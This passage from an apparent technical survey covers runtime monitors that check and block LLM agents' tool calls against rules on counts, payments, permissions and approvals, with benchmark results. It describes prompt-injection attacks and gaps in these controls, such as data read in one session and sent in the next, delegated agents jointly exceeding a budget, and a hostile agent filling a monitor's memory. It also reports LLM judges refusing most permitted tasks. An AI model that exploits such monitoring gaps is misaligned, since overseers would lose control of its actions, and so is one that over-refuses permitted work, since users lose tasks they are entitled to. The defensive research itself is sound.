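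Solutions to NP-complete problems, such as many scheduling puzzles, are easy to verify but may be hard to find. The problem in the last row can be translated into an extension of Presburger arithmetic whose complexity is still unknown, so it is decidable but not necessarily quick to solve.

Requiring a flat model rules out most of the flexibility that distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow. If the workflow could return from payments to collecting approvals, it would no longer be flat, because a run could then alternate between the two loops in infinitely many ways. The usual cautious model, in which the agent may attempt any call at any time, is even further from flat. The restriction suits fixed workflows like those Agentproof extracts.

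Decker and Pirogov's method uses flatness but doesn't require the system to be flat. It searches only runs that alternate between loops a limited number of times, though each loop can repeat any number of times. It translates the search into Presburger arithmetic and passes it to z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints. A single search covers infinitely many runs, and any breach it finds is real. If it finds none, a breach may still exist in runs with more alternation, so the user has to raise the limit and search again. If the system isn't flat, no limit guarantees a complete answer.

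A freeze formula with only one register cannot express Rule 4, but it can express the rule that no approval code occurs twice. That is a safety rule, and Lazić showed that checking such rules for contradictions is in EXPSPACE, even on infinite traces. Checking whether one of them implies another is still decidable, but not primitive recursive.

### Undecidable, therefore unusable?

A company should avoid every undecidable language if it needs a verdict on all possible traces for every set of rules, for instance because software has to approve each new policy before a task starts. In an undecidable language, the check may never end. With a time limit, it sometimes returns "unknown", and the company has to decide whether to run the agent anyway.

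The argument fails for monitoring. For example, a two-counter machine can try one odd number after another and halt if it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Whether the corresponding rules contradict each other depends on whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to determine for centuries. A monitor for parts 1 to 3 can work without the answer. It stores the number of the current instruction and the two balances, changes at most one balance by one at each event, and compares a balance with zero when the trace contains a zero test. Monitoring runs into the undecidable question only if the monitor must also report that a violation has become inevitable.

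Despite undecidability, software can still prove particular facts before a run. An engineer can replace a difficult rule with a weaker one in LTL. Every trace that obeys Rule 3 also obeys G (risk → O approve), which requires at least one approval before any high-risk action. If other rules conflict with this weaker rule, they also conflict with Rule 3. In the emergency example, checking the weaker rule is enough to find the conflict between the shutdown procedure and Rule 3. The check would miss the conflict in a run with one approval and two intrusions, because the single approval satisfies the weaker rule for both shutdowns.

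## Watching a rule while the agent runs

A monitor deals with a single trace, which has finitely many events so far, each with finitely many names and numbers. To evaluate Rule 5, it adds up the payments to payees the agent has paid and can ignore the infinitely many others it might have paid. Whether monitoring still takes few computing resources over a long run depends on what the monitor has to store between events and how early it has to report a violation.

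### Evaluating a trace that already exists

In *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) use a first-order version of LTL for rules about Android apps. In this logic, "for every x" ranges only over values that the current event carries. No algorithm can decide satisfiability for all its formulas, but evaluating a formula on a finite trace is PSPACE-complete. A program can evaluate the formula with nested loops, one for each quantifier or temporal operator. It stores only the current position of each loop, so it needs little memory. But it can be slow, since three nested loops over 1,000 events take up to a billion steps.

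A monitor that repeated the whole computation at every event would slow down as the trace grew. For LTL with past operators, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu found a way to avoid this, which Du and colleagues extend to counts. The monitor stores the truth value of each part of the formula at the latest event and computes the next values from these. For example, ¬logout S authenticate is true now if the current event is an authentication, or if the current event is not a logout and the formula was true at the previous event. For the rule that the agent reads only while logged in, a short trace gives these values:

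| Formula | 1: authenticate | 2: read | 3: logout | 4: read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| authenticate | true | false | false | false |
| ¬logout S authenticate | true | true | false | false |
| read → (¬logout S authenticate) | true | true | true | false |

The last row becomes false at event 4, where the monitor reports the breach. Between events, the monitor needs to store only one bit from the middle row, however long the run is.

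### When a count fits in fixed memory

A count can grow with the trace, so one might expect its monitor to need more and more memory. Du and colleagues prove exactly when it doesn't. Consider a rule that tests a condition on one count, and let the count rise through 0, 1, 2 and so on. The monitor can work in a fixed amount of memory if and only if the truth value of the condition eventually repeats with a fixed period. The first three conditions below pass this test, and the last one fails it:

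| Condition on the count x | Truth value as x rises from 0 | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 3 | true four times, then always false | period 1, from x = 4 |
| x is divisible by 3 | true, false, false, true, false, false and so on | period 3, from x = 0 |
| x² − 8x + 15 > 0 | false at 3, 4 and 5, otherwise true | period 1, from x = 6 |
| x is a square number | true at 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | none, because the gaps keep widening |

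A monitor with fixed memory can be right about every count only if the condition eventually repeats as the count grows. The memory has finitely many possible contents, so if the counted event keeps happening, the contents must eventually match an earlier state. From then on, the monitor goes through the same contents in the same order and gives the same verdicts.

It is also enough for the truth value to repeat with period T from some count b onwards. The monitor then counts normally up to b + T − 1 and goes back to b. For "divisible by 3", it counts 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, like the automaton for reviewing every third payment. Du and colleagues show that any condition of the form "this polynomial in x is greater than zero" qualifies, because a polynomial changes sign only finitely often. In their implementation, a person has to work out b and T for each rule and enter them.

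Rule 1 requires x ≤ 3. Its monitor counts to four and stops, because a fifth grant can't change the verdict. Storing a value from zero to four takes three bits. For a limit of a million grants, 20 bits are enough. The memory needed depends on the limit in the rule, not on the length of the run.

Rule 3 compares two counts. Du and colleagues use such a comparison as their example of a rule that needs growing memory, even if the monitor stores only the difference. But the memory grows very slowly. A balance of one million takes 20 bits, and each doubling adds one more, so an ordinary eight-byte variable is enough for any real run. Three such variables are enough for Rule 6. For single balances and averages, rules on either side of the theorem's exact boundary therefore differ in practice by only a few bytes of memory.

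The paper's condition for rules with two counts is less reliable. It requires that, when one count is fixed and the other rises, the truth value eventually repeats with a period that doesn't depend on the fixed count. As published, the condition also admits x ≤ y, which for every fixed y becomes false for good once x exceeds y and so repeats with period 1. But comparisons of this kind need growing memory, as the paper rightly says. The condition should also require the repetition to start at the same point whatever the fixed count is. That would exclude x ≤ y, where the starting point rises with y. It would still admit x + y ≤ 10, which needs only fixed memory because its truth value is constant from x = 11 onwards whatever y is.

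Du and colleagues tested their monitor inside the operating system of an emulated Android phone. An app made 1,000 calls of three kinds, such as sending a text message, and the monitor checked each call against rules with one to ten counters. A check took 6 to 8 microseconds on average on a 3.5 GHz Intel Xeon processor. The time did not rise with the length of the trace, and extra counters made little difference. For one rule, they also tried a simple monitor that recorded every event and searched the whole history at each check, and its time and memory use rose steadily. The memory figures, well over 200 megabytes, cover the whole emulator, so they confirm that the new monitor's memory use doesn't keep growing but don't show how much memory it uses.

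### Rules that store names, times and payments

A monitor for Rule 4 stores up to three system names, which take at most 192 bytes if each name is at most 64 bytes. Monitoring a limit on grants per hour also takes little memory if the limit is small. For "at most three grants in any hour", the monitor stores the times of the last three grants. When the next grant comes, it checks whether the oldest of the three was within the last hour.

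Kekatos and colleagues ran a rule of this kind in MonPoly, with an alarm at the third adjustment of a device within six hours. The monitor reported three adjustments that were close together and accepted adjustments more than six hours apart. They had to write the test logs themselves because none of the three collections of agent runs they examined contained real timestamps. A monitor cannot check such a rule without times in the trace, however much memory it has.

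Rule 5 needs much more memory, because every payment from the last 24 hours may matter. If an agent pays 100,000 payees four times a day each, the monitor stores 400,000 payments. If the payee's identifier takes eight bytes, the amount in cents four and the time four, each record takes 16 bytes and the whole day takes 6.4 megabytes. A running total for each payee adds 0.8 megabytes, but the monitor then doesn't have to add up old payments again. It adds each new payment to the payee's total and subtracts those that are now more than 24 hours old. Even if the index that finds a payee's records triples the memory, an ordinary phone could hold all of it.

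This estimate depends on the number of payments per day, so it is the same after a year as after the first day. But a faulty or hostile agent that made 10,000 one-cent payments a second, each to a new payee, could fill 13.8 gigabytes with records in a day without breaking Rule 5. A separate limit on the number of payments per day prevents this, and its monitor needs far less memory.

If a few payees receive very many payments, the monitor can store a total for each clock hour instead of each payment. A 24-hour window touches at most 25 clock hours, so 25 totals per payee are enough. This method catches every real breach but occasionally reports a false one. Suppose a payee receives 6,000 dollars on Monday at 9:05 and 5,000 dollars on Tuesday at 9:30. The payments are more than 24 hours apart, but the 24-hour window ending at Tuesday's payment includes part of Monday's hour from 9 to 10. A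 monitor that counts the whole of that hour finds 11,000 dollars and reports a breach.

Some rules, such as the ban on reusing approval codes, require the monitor to remember items forever. At eight bytes each, a million used codes take 8 megabytes and a billion take 8 gigabytes. The company can avoid storing every used code by numbering the codes and requiring each one to have a higher number than the last one used. The monitor then stores only the last number used, but the agent can no longer use a code that it skipped.

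Bauer and colleagues also discuss formulas that require growing memory with any monitor. For other formulas, memory grows only because of how the monitor works. One common method rewrites the rule after each event into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. In one of their examples, a condition triggers a permanent requirement, and rewriting adds another copy of the requirement at every new event, although one copy would be enough. They compared this method with a new kind of automaton that starts a smaller automaton for each data value it has to follow. In this example, on random traces of 100 events, the rewritten formula kept growing while the automaton stayed about the same size.

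### When a breach becomes inevitable

Sometimes a breach is certain before it happens. Nine grants in a row bring the average in Rule 6 exactly to its limit of five, so the agent has not yet broken the rule. But if each event can add or remove only one permission, the agent will hold at least eight at the tenth event, which brings the sum to at least 53 when only 50 is allowed. The agent will break the rule whatever it does next, so the nine grants are already a bad prefix.

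After eight grants, the agent could still have avoided the breach. Its credit, which grows by five at each event and shrinks by the number of permissions held, was then four. If it had returned one permission at each of the next three events, the credit would have fallen to two, then to one, and stayed at one. In general, an agent with k permissions, where k is at least six, uses up (k − 5)(k − 6)/2 units of credit while it reduces its holdings to five. The monitor can therefore warn as soon as the credit is below this amount. It needs no more memory to do this, because it already stores both the credit and the number of permissions.

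The warning can come much earlier when the agent's average is well below the limit to begin with. After 1,000 events without any permissions, an agent that collects one permission at every event exceeds the limit at its 105th grant, but the breach is already inevitable at the 76th. An overseer who only looked at the average would see a compliant agent for another 28 grants.

For Rules 1 to 5 on their own, an early warning adds nothing. An agent that has obeyed them so far can keep obeying them by doing nothing, so the trace becomes bad only at the step that crosses the limit, and a simple threshold check detects the violation at that step. Early warnings become useful when the agent also has duties. Suppose that, besides obeying Rule 1, the agent must eventually obtain a permission on each of two particular servers. If it uses its first two grants elsewhere, only one is left for the two servers,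 so it can no longer comply with both rules. A monitor that checked only the grants so far would not report anything yet.

No general method can provide every early warning in a language rich enough to make satisfiability undecidable. Bauer and colleagues prove this by reducing satisfiability to early warning. For any formula φ, the rule X φ requires the trace to satisfy φ from the second event onwards. Any single event is then a bad prefix for this rule if and only if no trace satisfies φ. A monitor that recognised every bad prefix would therefore decide satisfiability.

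For LTL, this makes early warning PSPACE-complete, but the hard part of the computation can be done before the run by building an automaton. For their first-order logic, the problem is undecidable, so no monitor can give every warning at the earliest possible event. Their monitor gives only correct verdicts, but it may report "inconclusive" when a breach is already certain. For rules that consist of "always" and a condition on the past, users lose only advance notice, because the condition becomes false at the event that breaks the rule and the monitor can detect it then.

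Undecidability also appears in a language with numbers but no quantifiers. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, study formulas that can compare a variable's value at one event with its value at the next. Their monitor should report whether the trace satisfies or violates the formula and whether this can still change, which gives four possible verdicts. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every formula. A formula can describe a counter by requiring x at the next event to equal x + 1, and with two counters it can again describe any computer program. The problem becomes decidable if formulas can only compare values within the same event, but that restriction excludes a running balance, whose next value depends on its current one. Felli and colleagues also identify classes of formulas that compare successive values and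 remain decidable.

*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) extends this to data in tables. Its example is an agent that looks for the cheapest ticket to a concert. The agent sees one offer at a time and bookmarks an offer if it is cheaper than the one it has. Suppose the user wants to know whether the agent will end up with a particular 100-euro ticket. Once the agent has bookmarked a cheaper one, it can no longer end up with that ticket, but a monitor that considers only the events so far would not detect this until the end of the run. The paper's method combines an automaton that tracks the order of events with a solver that reasons about prices.

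The conclusion in this example depends on the price of a known ticket never changing. Gianola and colleagues build this into their definition of a continuation, which can add new tickets but can't alter facts about old ones. Similarly, if a company monitors payments with a table of payees and their owners, and can correct the table during the run, a breach that looks inevitable may not be. Gianola and colleagues also identify decidable classes of rules that combine sums and comparisons with lookups in a fixed database, and they have built a prototype.

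Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, return to rewriting and add a satisfiability check after each event. Suppose a number x has to rise at every event and must equal 2 at some point. If its first two values are 0 and 3, the rewritten rule requires x to keep rising from 3 and still reach 2. No continuation can satisfy this, so the monitor reports a permanent violation. An automaton that treats "x rises" and "x equals 2" as unrelated propositions would miss it.

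Rewriting needs no advance preparation and considers only the trace that occurs. The usual method first builds an automaton that covers every possible trace, which can take doubly exponential time. On formulas without arithmetic, rewriting solved 18% more test cases than the automaton method, and running both in parallel solved about 30% more. In the cases that both could solve, the automaton was about twice as fast. With arithmetic, building the automaton often never finished, and rewriting was both faster and more successful. The undecidability result applies to rewriting too, so a company that wants early warnings needs a time limit for each check and a plain monitor to fall back on.

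### Measured costs per event

The 2026 measurements on agents cover plain monitoring, without a search through possible futures. Kekatos and colleagues ran three monitors on each tool call made by agents that plan medical evacuations. One checked the order and timing of events, another locations, and the third the content of texts. Together they took 5.2 microseconds per call on average, and 99% of calls took at most 13.3 microseconds. The monitors ran on an Apple M4 Pro, in a single thread inside the same Python process as the rest of the software. The figures exclude language model and network time.

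Calls that need only a table lookup take about 1.4 microseconds to check. Calls that involve a place or a medical record take longer, because the monitor has to find a shortest path on a map or between computers. The rules on order and timing are therefore the faster ones to check, and they are also the most similar to the rules on accumulation.

The 65,000 measurements come from replaying 65 tool calls from 18 short traces a thousand times, so the test would not reveal a monitor that slows down after a million events. The researchers timed monitors they wrote for this purpose and used MonPoly to confirm the verdicts on order and timing, so the 5.2 microseconds don't measure the speed of a general tool for first-order rules.

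The software that connects a monitor to an agent can take much longer than the monitor itself. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a framework that intercepts an agent's tool calls and passes each monitor the data it needs. On an Apple M3 Pro, a tool call in AgenticRV took 298 microseconds without a monitor, 574 with one and 1,167 with eight. These figures exclude any real checking, because the test monitors returned an answer immediately. They also exclude start-up, simultaneous calls, monitors on other computers and delays in the protocols that connect agents with remote tools. The first monitor added 276 microseconds to each call, about 50 times as long as all three checks by Kekatos and colleagues took, although the two tests used different computers.

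Both durations are short compared with the time a language model takes. If a model call takes one second, the three checks add about one part in 190,000, and the whole tool call with eight monitors adds about 0.1%. An average Toolathlon task took 548 seconds without a policy. Even if all 574 microseconds of a monitored call were extra time, an agent would have to make more than 9,000 tool calls in such a task before monitoring added 1%.

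This comparison holds for rules about recorded names, numbers and times. If a rule depends on what a text means, such as whether an email reveals a secret, and the monitor uses a language model to judge it, each check takes as long as a model call. Large inputs also slow the monitor. When Ferrando passed 256 kilobytes of data to a monitor, copying all the fields took about 246 microseconds longer than skipping the event, and computing the data's digital fingerprint took 751 microseconds longer.

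A developer can save time by sending each monitor only the events and fields it needs, but this can change the verdict. Ferrando points out that a limit expressed in numbers of events refers to the events that reach the monitor. Rule 6 is an average over all events, including reads. If an agent spends 1,000 events reading without any permissions and the framework filters out those reads, the monitor's average omits them. The monitor then raises a false alarm at the tenth grant, which the rule allows. Rule 1 counts only grants, so its monitor can safely ignore all other events.

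## Blocking the action that would cross the limit

A monitor that reports a fourth grant after it has happened leaves the agent with four permissions. To prevent the breach, software has to evaluate each request before the permission is granted and be able to refuse it. It also needs a count that other agents can't change between the check and the grant. Some refusals will block steps that a legitimate task needs, so the company also has to decide how such a task can continue.

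### What halting a run can enforce

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if its sole power is to halt a run and it must decide from the events so far. If a rule is not a safety property, some forbidden trace has no bad prefix, which means that at every point along it the agent could still go on to obey the rule. The monitor must either let that trace through or halt it at a point where it would also cut off an allowed run that begins the same way.

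Software can only remind an agent of a rule such as "the agent eventually gives back every permission." *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a supervisor, ContrAgent, that does this. When a session is about to end, ContrAgent lists the duties still open and prompts the agent to carry them out. If the agent doesn't, ContrAgent records a failure.

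Rules 1 to 5 are safety properties, and a monitor can enforce them without halting the run. Only a grant can break Rules 1, 2 and 4, only a high-risk action can break Rule 3, and only a payment can break Rule 5. The monitor adds the proposed event to its record. If the updated record breaks a rule, the monitor blocks the event and restores the old record, and the agent can carry on with other work.

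Under Rule 6, the monitor has to intervene before the event that would break the rule. Nine grants in a row make a breach inevitable, and the monitor would then have to halt the run, so it has to refuse the ninth grant to keep the agent working. After eight grants it even has to refuse reads, because the agent's credit only just covers returning permissions one at a time.

### Events that the monitor can only observe

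David Basin and other researchers behind MonPoly later refined Schneider's result by distinguishing events that a mechanism can prevent from events that it can only observe. If an event that it can only observe breaks a rule, the mechanism cannot prevent the breach by refusing the event.

Suppose an agent has three permissions and an administrator gives it a fourth. A monitor that intercepts only the agent's tool calls detects this grant afterwards, if at all, and by then the agent has broken Rule 2. No monitor can stop time from passing either. If a rule requires the agent to return each permission within an hour, the passage of time can break it unless the monitor can revoke permissions. Time can't break Rule 5, because old payments only drop out of the total.

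The company can move the check for Rule 2 into the permission system, where it covers grants by everyone. Or it can change the rule to "while the agent holds more than three permissions, it may do nothing except return one". A monitor of tool calls can enforce this version if it is notified of the administrator's grant before the agent's next call.

ContrAgent builds the distinction into its rules. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. The environment includes permissions granted by others and the actions of other agents. A poorly chosen assumption can therefore void a limit. For example, a contract might assume that nobody else gives the agent permissions and guarantee that the agent holds at most three. Once an administrator grants one, the assumption has permanently failed, so the guarantee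 no longer binds the agent, which could then collect ten more. The reworded rule avoids this problem because it needs no assumption.

### Two agents and one limit

Now suppose that two agents work in parallel under one account, with a shared limit of three permissions. The account already has two:

| Step | What happens | Permissions on the account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A's monitor reads the count and finds two | 2 |
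| 2 | Agent B's monitor reads the count and finds two | 2 |
| 3 | A's monitor allows one more grant | 3 |
| 4 | B's monitor allows one more grant | 4 |

Both monitors applied the rule correctly to the number they had read, but B's number was out of date by step 4. Programmers call this a race condition. With ten agents, the account could end up with twelve permissions. The same can happen with money. If a supplier has received 9,000 dollars, two simultaneous payments of 1,000 dollars bring the total to 11,000.

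The remedy is to check the count and record the grant in one indivisible step. A's monitor then raises the count to three before B's monitor can read it, so B's monitor refuses the grant. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) requires this for a system that controls what agents may do on a user's behalf. The system updates the budget indivisibly before each action and admits actions one at a time.

If an action, such as granting a permission, takes too long for every other agent to wait, the monitor can reserve a place under the limit and let other checks proceed while the action runs. If the grant fails, the monitor releases the reservation. If the connection drops and the outcome is unknown, the reservation has to stay until someone finds out. For a revocation, the monitor lowers the count only after the permission system has confirmed it.

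Reservations also help when nobody knows in advance how much a call will use, as with the research agent in Agent Contracts that overran its token budget. A monitor could reserve the most tokens the call may use, provided the model's software enforces that maximum, and then return any unused tokens. But a reservation can block another agent's request and then turn out to be unnecessary.

Delegation can also let agents exceed a limit together when each stays within it individually. Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it, because it inherits that agent's limits and usage so far. But the theorem only compares agents along a single chain. Suppose an agent has used two of three units and delegates to two others. Each inherits one unused unit, which satisfies the theorem, but together they could bring the total to four. Preventing this requires a shared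 counter or a division of the remaining budget, as in Agent Contracts.

### A solver that checks each proposed call

Agent-C, the system whose specification compared a customer's login with the owner of an order, blocks tool calls while the language model is still generating them. Its rule language has five predicates. Forall and Exists constrain calls to a single tool, while Before, After and Seq each relate two calls. Kamath and colleagues translate these predicates into first-order logic. For example, the rule that an agent must open a file before reading it becomes "for every time t at which the agent reads a file, there is an earlier time t′ at which it opened the same file".

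For each proposed call, Agent-C takes four steps:

1. It fetches any data from the tools that the rules mention, such as who owns an order.
2. It gives the solver z3 the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call.
3. The solver looks for a continuation of the trace that obeys the rules.
4. If there is one, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can regenerate from the start of the tool call, but with commercial models it has to resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failed attempts, it adds an error message to the trace for the model to read.

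The solver has two minutes for each question. Agent-C's formulas can multiply whole numbers, and no solver can answer every question about such formulas. If the solver gives no answer, Agent-C discards the call, so a timeout may block a useful step but can't allow a breach.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, of which 115 concern a shop and 50 an airline. Conformance is the share of runs that obeyed the policy. Utility is the share that obeyed the policy and also completed the task:

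| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

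With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every setting, including 34 extra tasks in which a hostile user tried to get the agent to break the policy. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the hostile user's goal in five of the 17 shop tasks (29%).

The perfect score follows from the design and means that the agents obeyed the rules as the researchers encoded them. The utility figures are more informative, but they don't show that blocking makes agents more capable. A run that completes its task by breaking the policy counts as a failure, so Agent-C can raise utility just by redirecting such runs to a permitted route. With Qwen3-32B, enforcement also increased the average time for an ordinary task to 480 seconds, from 333 without any guardrail.

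Agent-C's language has no counts or sums over the trace. Although a rule can add and multiply the values it mentions, each predicate relates at most two calls. A rule can therefore forbid a second grant, but no rule can distinguish a trace with three identical grants from a trace with four. A developer can get around this with a function that reads the number of grants from the permission system, in which case ordinary code does the counting, as with AgentLTL.

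### Counters next to an automaton

ContrAgent has counters built in. Its contracts use LTL on finite traces, and the limit "at most two transfers" is

G (Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2)

ContrAgent keeps the counter outside the automaton. Before each call, it adds the call to the counter, evaluates the comparison, and passes only "true" or "false" to the automaton. If ContrAgent rejects the call, it undoes the change to the counter.

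Software that looks for contradictions usually has no access to the meaning of a count kept outside the formula. ContrAgent partly fixes this by giving the solver rules for how comparisons relate, such as that a count can't be both at most five and more than seven. Xiao and colleagues don't describe similar rules linking counts to individual calls, so the check might miss that a limit of three grants conflicts with a duty to obtain permissions on five servers.

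The built-in quantities include the number of calls to a tool, the number of consecutive calls and the tokens used. These are enough for Rule 1. They don't include a running sum of payments or the difference between two counts, so a developer would have to add counters for Rules 3 and 5. Failed calls also appear to use up the limit, because the counter records calls and not their results.

In SOPBench, a test of whether agents follow written procedures, some customer requests are permitted and others forbidden. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

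| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The two methods that relied on a model's judgement refused many permitted requests, while ContrAgent refused almost none. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 68% of permitted ones. The results don't separate limits on totals from other rules. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

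### Combinations that somebody has listed

A count doesn't show which permissions an agent has. The agent that could redirect a supplier's payments and delete the record had only three permissions, which Rules 1 and 2 allow. Muruaga's system instead prohibits combinations. It sorts tools into classes such as "read" and "send externally", stores which classes the agent has used in the session, and blocks any action that would complete a listed pair. It blocks longer combinations only if they occur in a given order, such as reading a document, writing a copy and sending it to a colleague. These rules need no counting. In LTL, the prohibition on using both class a and class b is ¬(F a ∧ F b).

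Muruaga proves that no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. If an outcome requires both actions of a listed pair, whichever comes first is already in the record when the agent attempts the other. The guarantee therefore depends on the list containing at least one necessary pair for every prohibited outcome. It also requires the system to admit actions one at a time and the list to stay the same during the session.

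Muruaga tested the blocking on InjecAgent, a collection of simulated attacks, and found that it depends heavily on the list. With the full list, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. After Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% succeeded.

In a second test, Muruaga inserted attacks into 609 AgentDojo runs, as if an attacker controlled the model, and 18 of them succeeded. Four succeeded because the list lacked the pair "read, delete". The other 14 used the same class of action as the user's own task, such as creating an unwanted calendar event.

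The lists can be short because the classes are broad. Muruaga sorts the 32 tools in AgentDojo's office environment into eight classes. These classes form 28 pairs, and the policy prohibits seven of them, along with eight longer sequences. If each tool had its own class, someone would have to consider 496 pairs.

A limit on the number of permissions doesn't require such a list, and it restricts how many permissions an agent can combine in ways nobody foresaw. A company can use both the list and the limit. Muruaga's system also has budgets, and in one test with a limit of two transfers, it refused the third.

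The record of combinations and the budgets each cover only one session. One of Muruaga's own attacks reads data in one session and sends it in the next, and the system allows this attack. Like a Sapien policy, the system would therefore miss dangerous grants spread over several sessions.

### A task that stops halfway

Suppose an agent under Rule 1 moves a web shop to a new database. It obtains permission to read the migration guide, then to copy the data, then to switch off the old database. It needs a fourth permission to connect the shop to the new database, but the monitor blocks the request. The shop is left offline, partly because reading a harmless guide used up a third of the limit. The trace obeys Rule 1, but the company is worse off than if the agent had never started.

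The company can exempt harmless permissions from the count. The agent can also reserve all four grants before it changes anything, so that any refusal comes while the shop still works. But an agent often discovers what it needs only during the work, so the company should make sure that undoing a step never requires another grant.

How much a refusal costs also depends on whether the agent can do anything about it:

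| Rule | How the agent can continue after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only without further grants |
| 2 | By returning a permission |
| 3 | By obtaining an approval |
| 4 | By using one of the three systems it already has |
| 5 | By paying less, or waiting until earlier payments are more than 24 hours old |
| 6 | By returning permissions |

One reason not to apply Agent-C's utility figures to limits on totals is that regenerating a refused call is pointless under Rule 1, because every version of a fourth grant breaks the rule. By contrast, an agent that may not look up an order before authentication can authenticate the customer and try again.

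A blocked agent may give up even when it could still complete the task. On SOPBench's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues found that the agent was told why the action was refused and was free to try again, but didn't.

### Refusal, approval or a higher limit

Muruaga measured how many more user tasks an agent completes when a person can approve blocked actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on 949 AgentDojo pairs of a user's task and an attack. The share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved actions blocked only because they lacked approval. In the banking environment, completion was 69% without the system, 50% with refusal and 59% with approval. Because the person was simulated, these figures don't include the delay or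 the reviewer's time.

In Muruaga's design, an approval is valid for one use of one exact action, with its parameters, in one session. This closes the gap in Rule 3, which doesn't tie approvals to particular actions. But a reviewer who sees only the request for a fourth permission, like a check that considers each grant alone, can't tell that granting it would cross the limit, so the request should also show the three permissions the agent already has.

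Raising the limit causes fewer interruptions but authorises steps that nobody has seen. Raising it from three grants to five, for example, allows any two further permissions, including the most dangerous. Muruaga reports that Progent, another control system for agents, automatically applies changes that narrow an agent's permissions but requires explicit approval for changes that widen them.

Muruaga's system sets budgets at the start of a session. Every action has to pass all the checks, so an approval can't override an exhausted budget. An operator might then start a new session to finish the task. This would restore the budget but also erase the record of combinations, so the agent could complete a prohibited pair. Raising the limit within the same session would be safer because it would keep the record.

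For Rules 2 and 4, refusing the action is often enough, since the agent can return a permission or stay on the systems it has. Approval suits a single exception, such as the fourth grant that would bring the shop back online. If many legitimate tasks stop at the same point, the limit is probably too low, and approving each exception would only get reviewers into the habit of approving.

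## What sequence rules have caught in recorded agent runs

Rules about the order of actions flagged about 70% of recorded attacks, but also many harmless runs. Rules that use data raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. There are hardly any results on whether rules on totals catch harm, partly because recorded traces lack the information that a count needs. So far, this evidence only partly supports advocates of richer rule languages, who expect rules on data and totals to catch harm that simpler rules miss when an agent's actions are individually permitted.

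### Five rules about approval

Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, the monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, to check agent runs that other researchers had recorded, and ran no agents themselves. One collection of runs, STAC, contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but together cause harm. AgentDojo contains runs with and without attacks and records whether each attack succeeded. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

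Each of the five rules requires an approval earlier in the trace for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A program sorted tools into these types by words in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer". Within a single run, plain LTL can state all five rules. The deletion rule, for example, is G (delete → O approve).

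| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, harmful chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures come from runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Across the 22 models with recorded runs, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs.

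An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes in time. On AgentDojo, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 1,012 of the successful attacks and at that call in another 342. On STAC, it came before the final call in only 57 chains and at that call in 297. An alarm at the final call is still in time if software checks the call before it runs, as Agent-C does.

The results depended heavily on the agent's job. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 harmless runs (79.2%), because a banking agent's purpose is to move money. On the travel tasks, where agents rarely move money or send data, the rules flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that such rules can select runs for human review but are too imprecise to block actions.

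### Why a list of risky words would have done as well

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o contains an approval, so the approval condition in each rule never made a difference. "No deletion without an earlier approval" became "no deletion", and the monitor only flagged risky types of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In STAC, only six of the 483 chains contain an approval among their tool calls. The collections also lack real timestamps, so the researchers could not use them to test rules with time limits.

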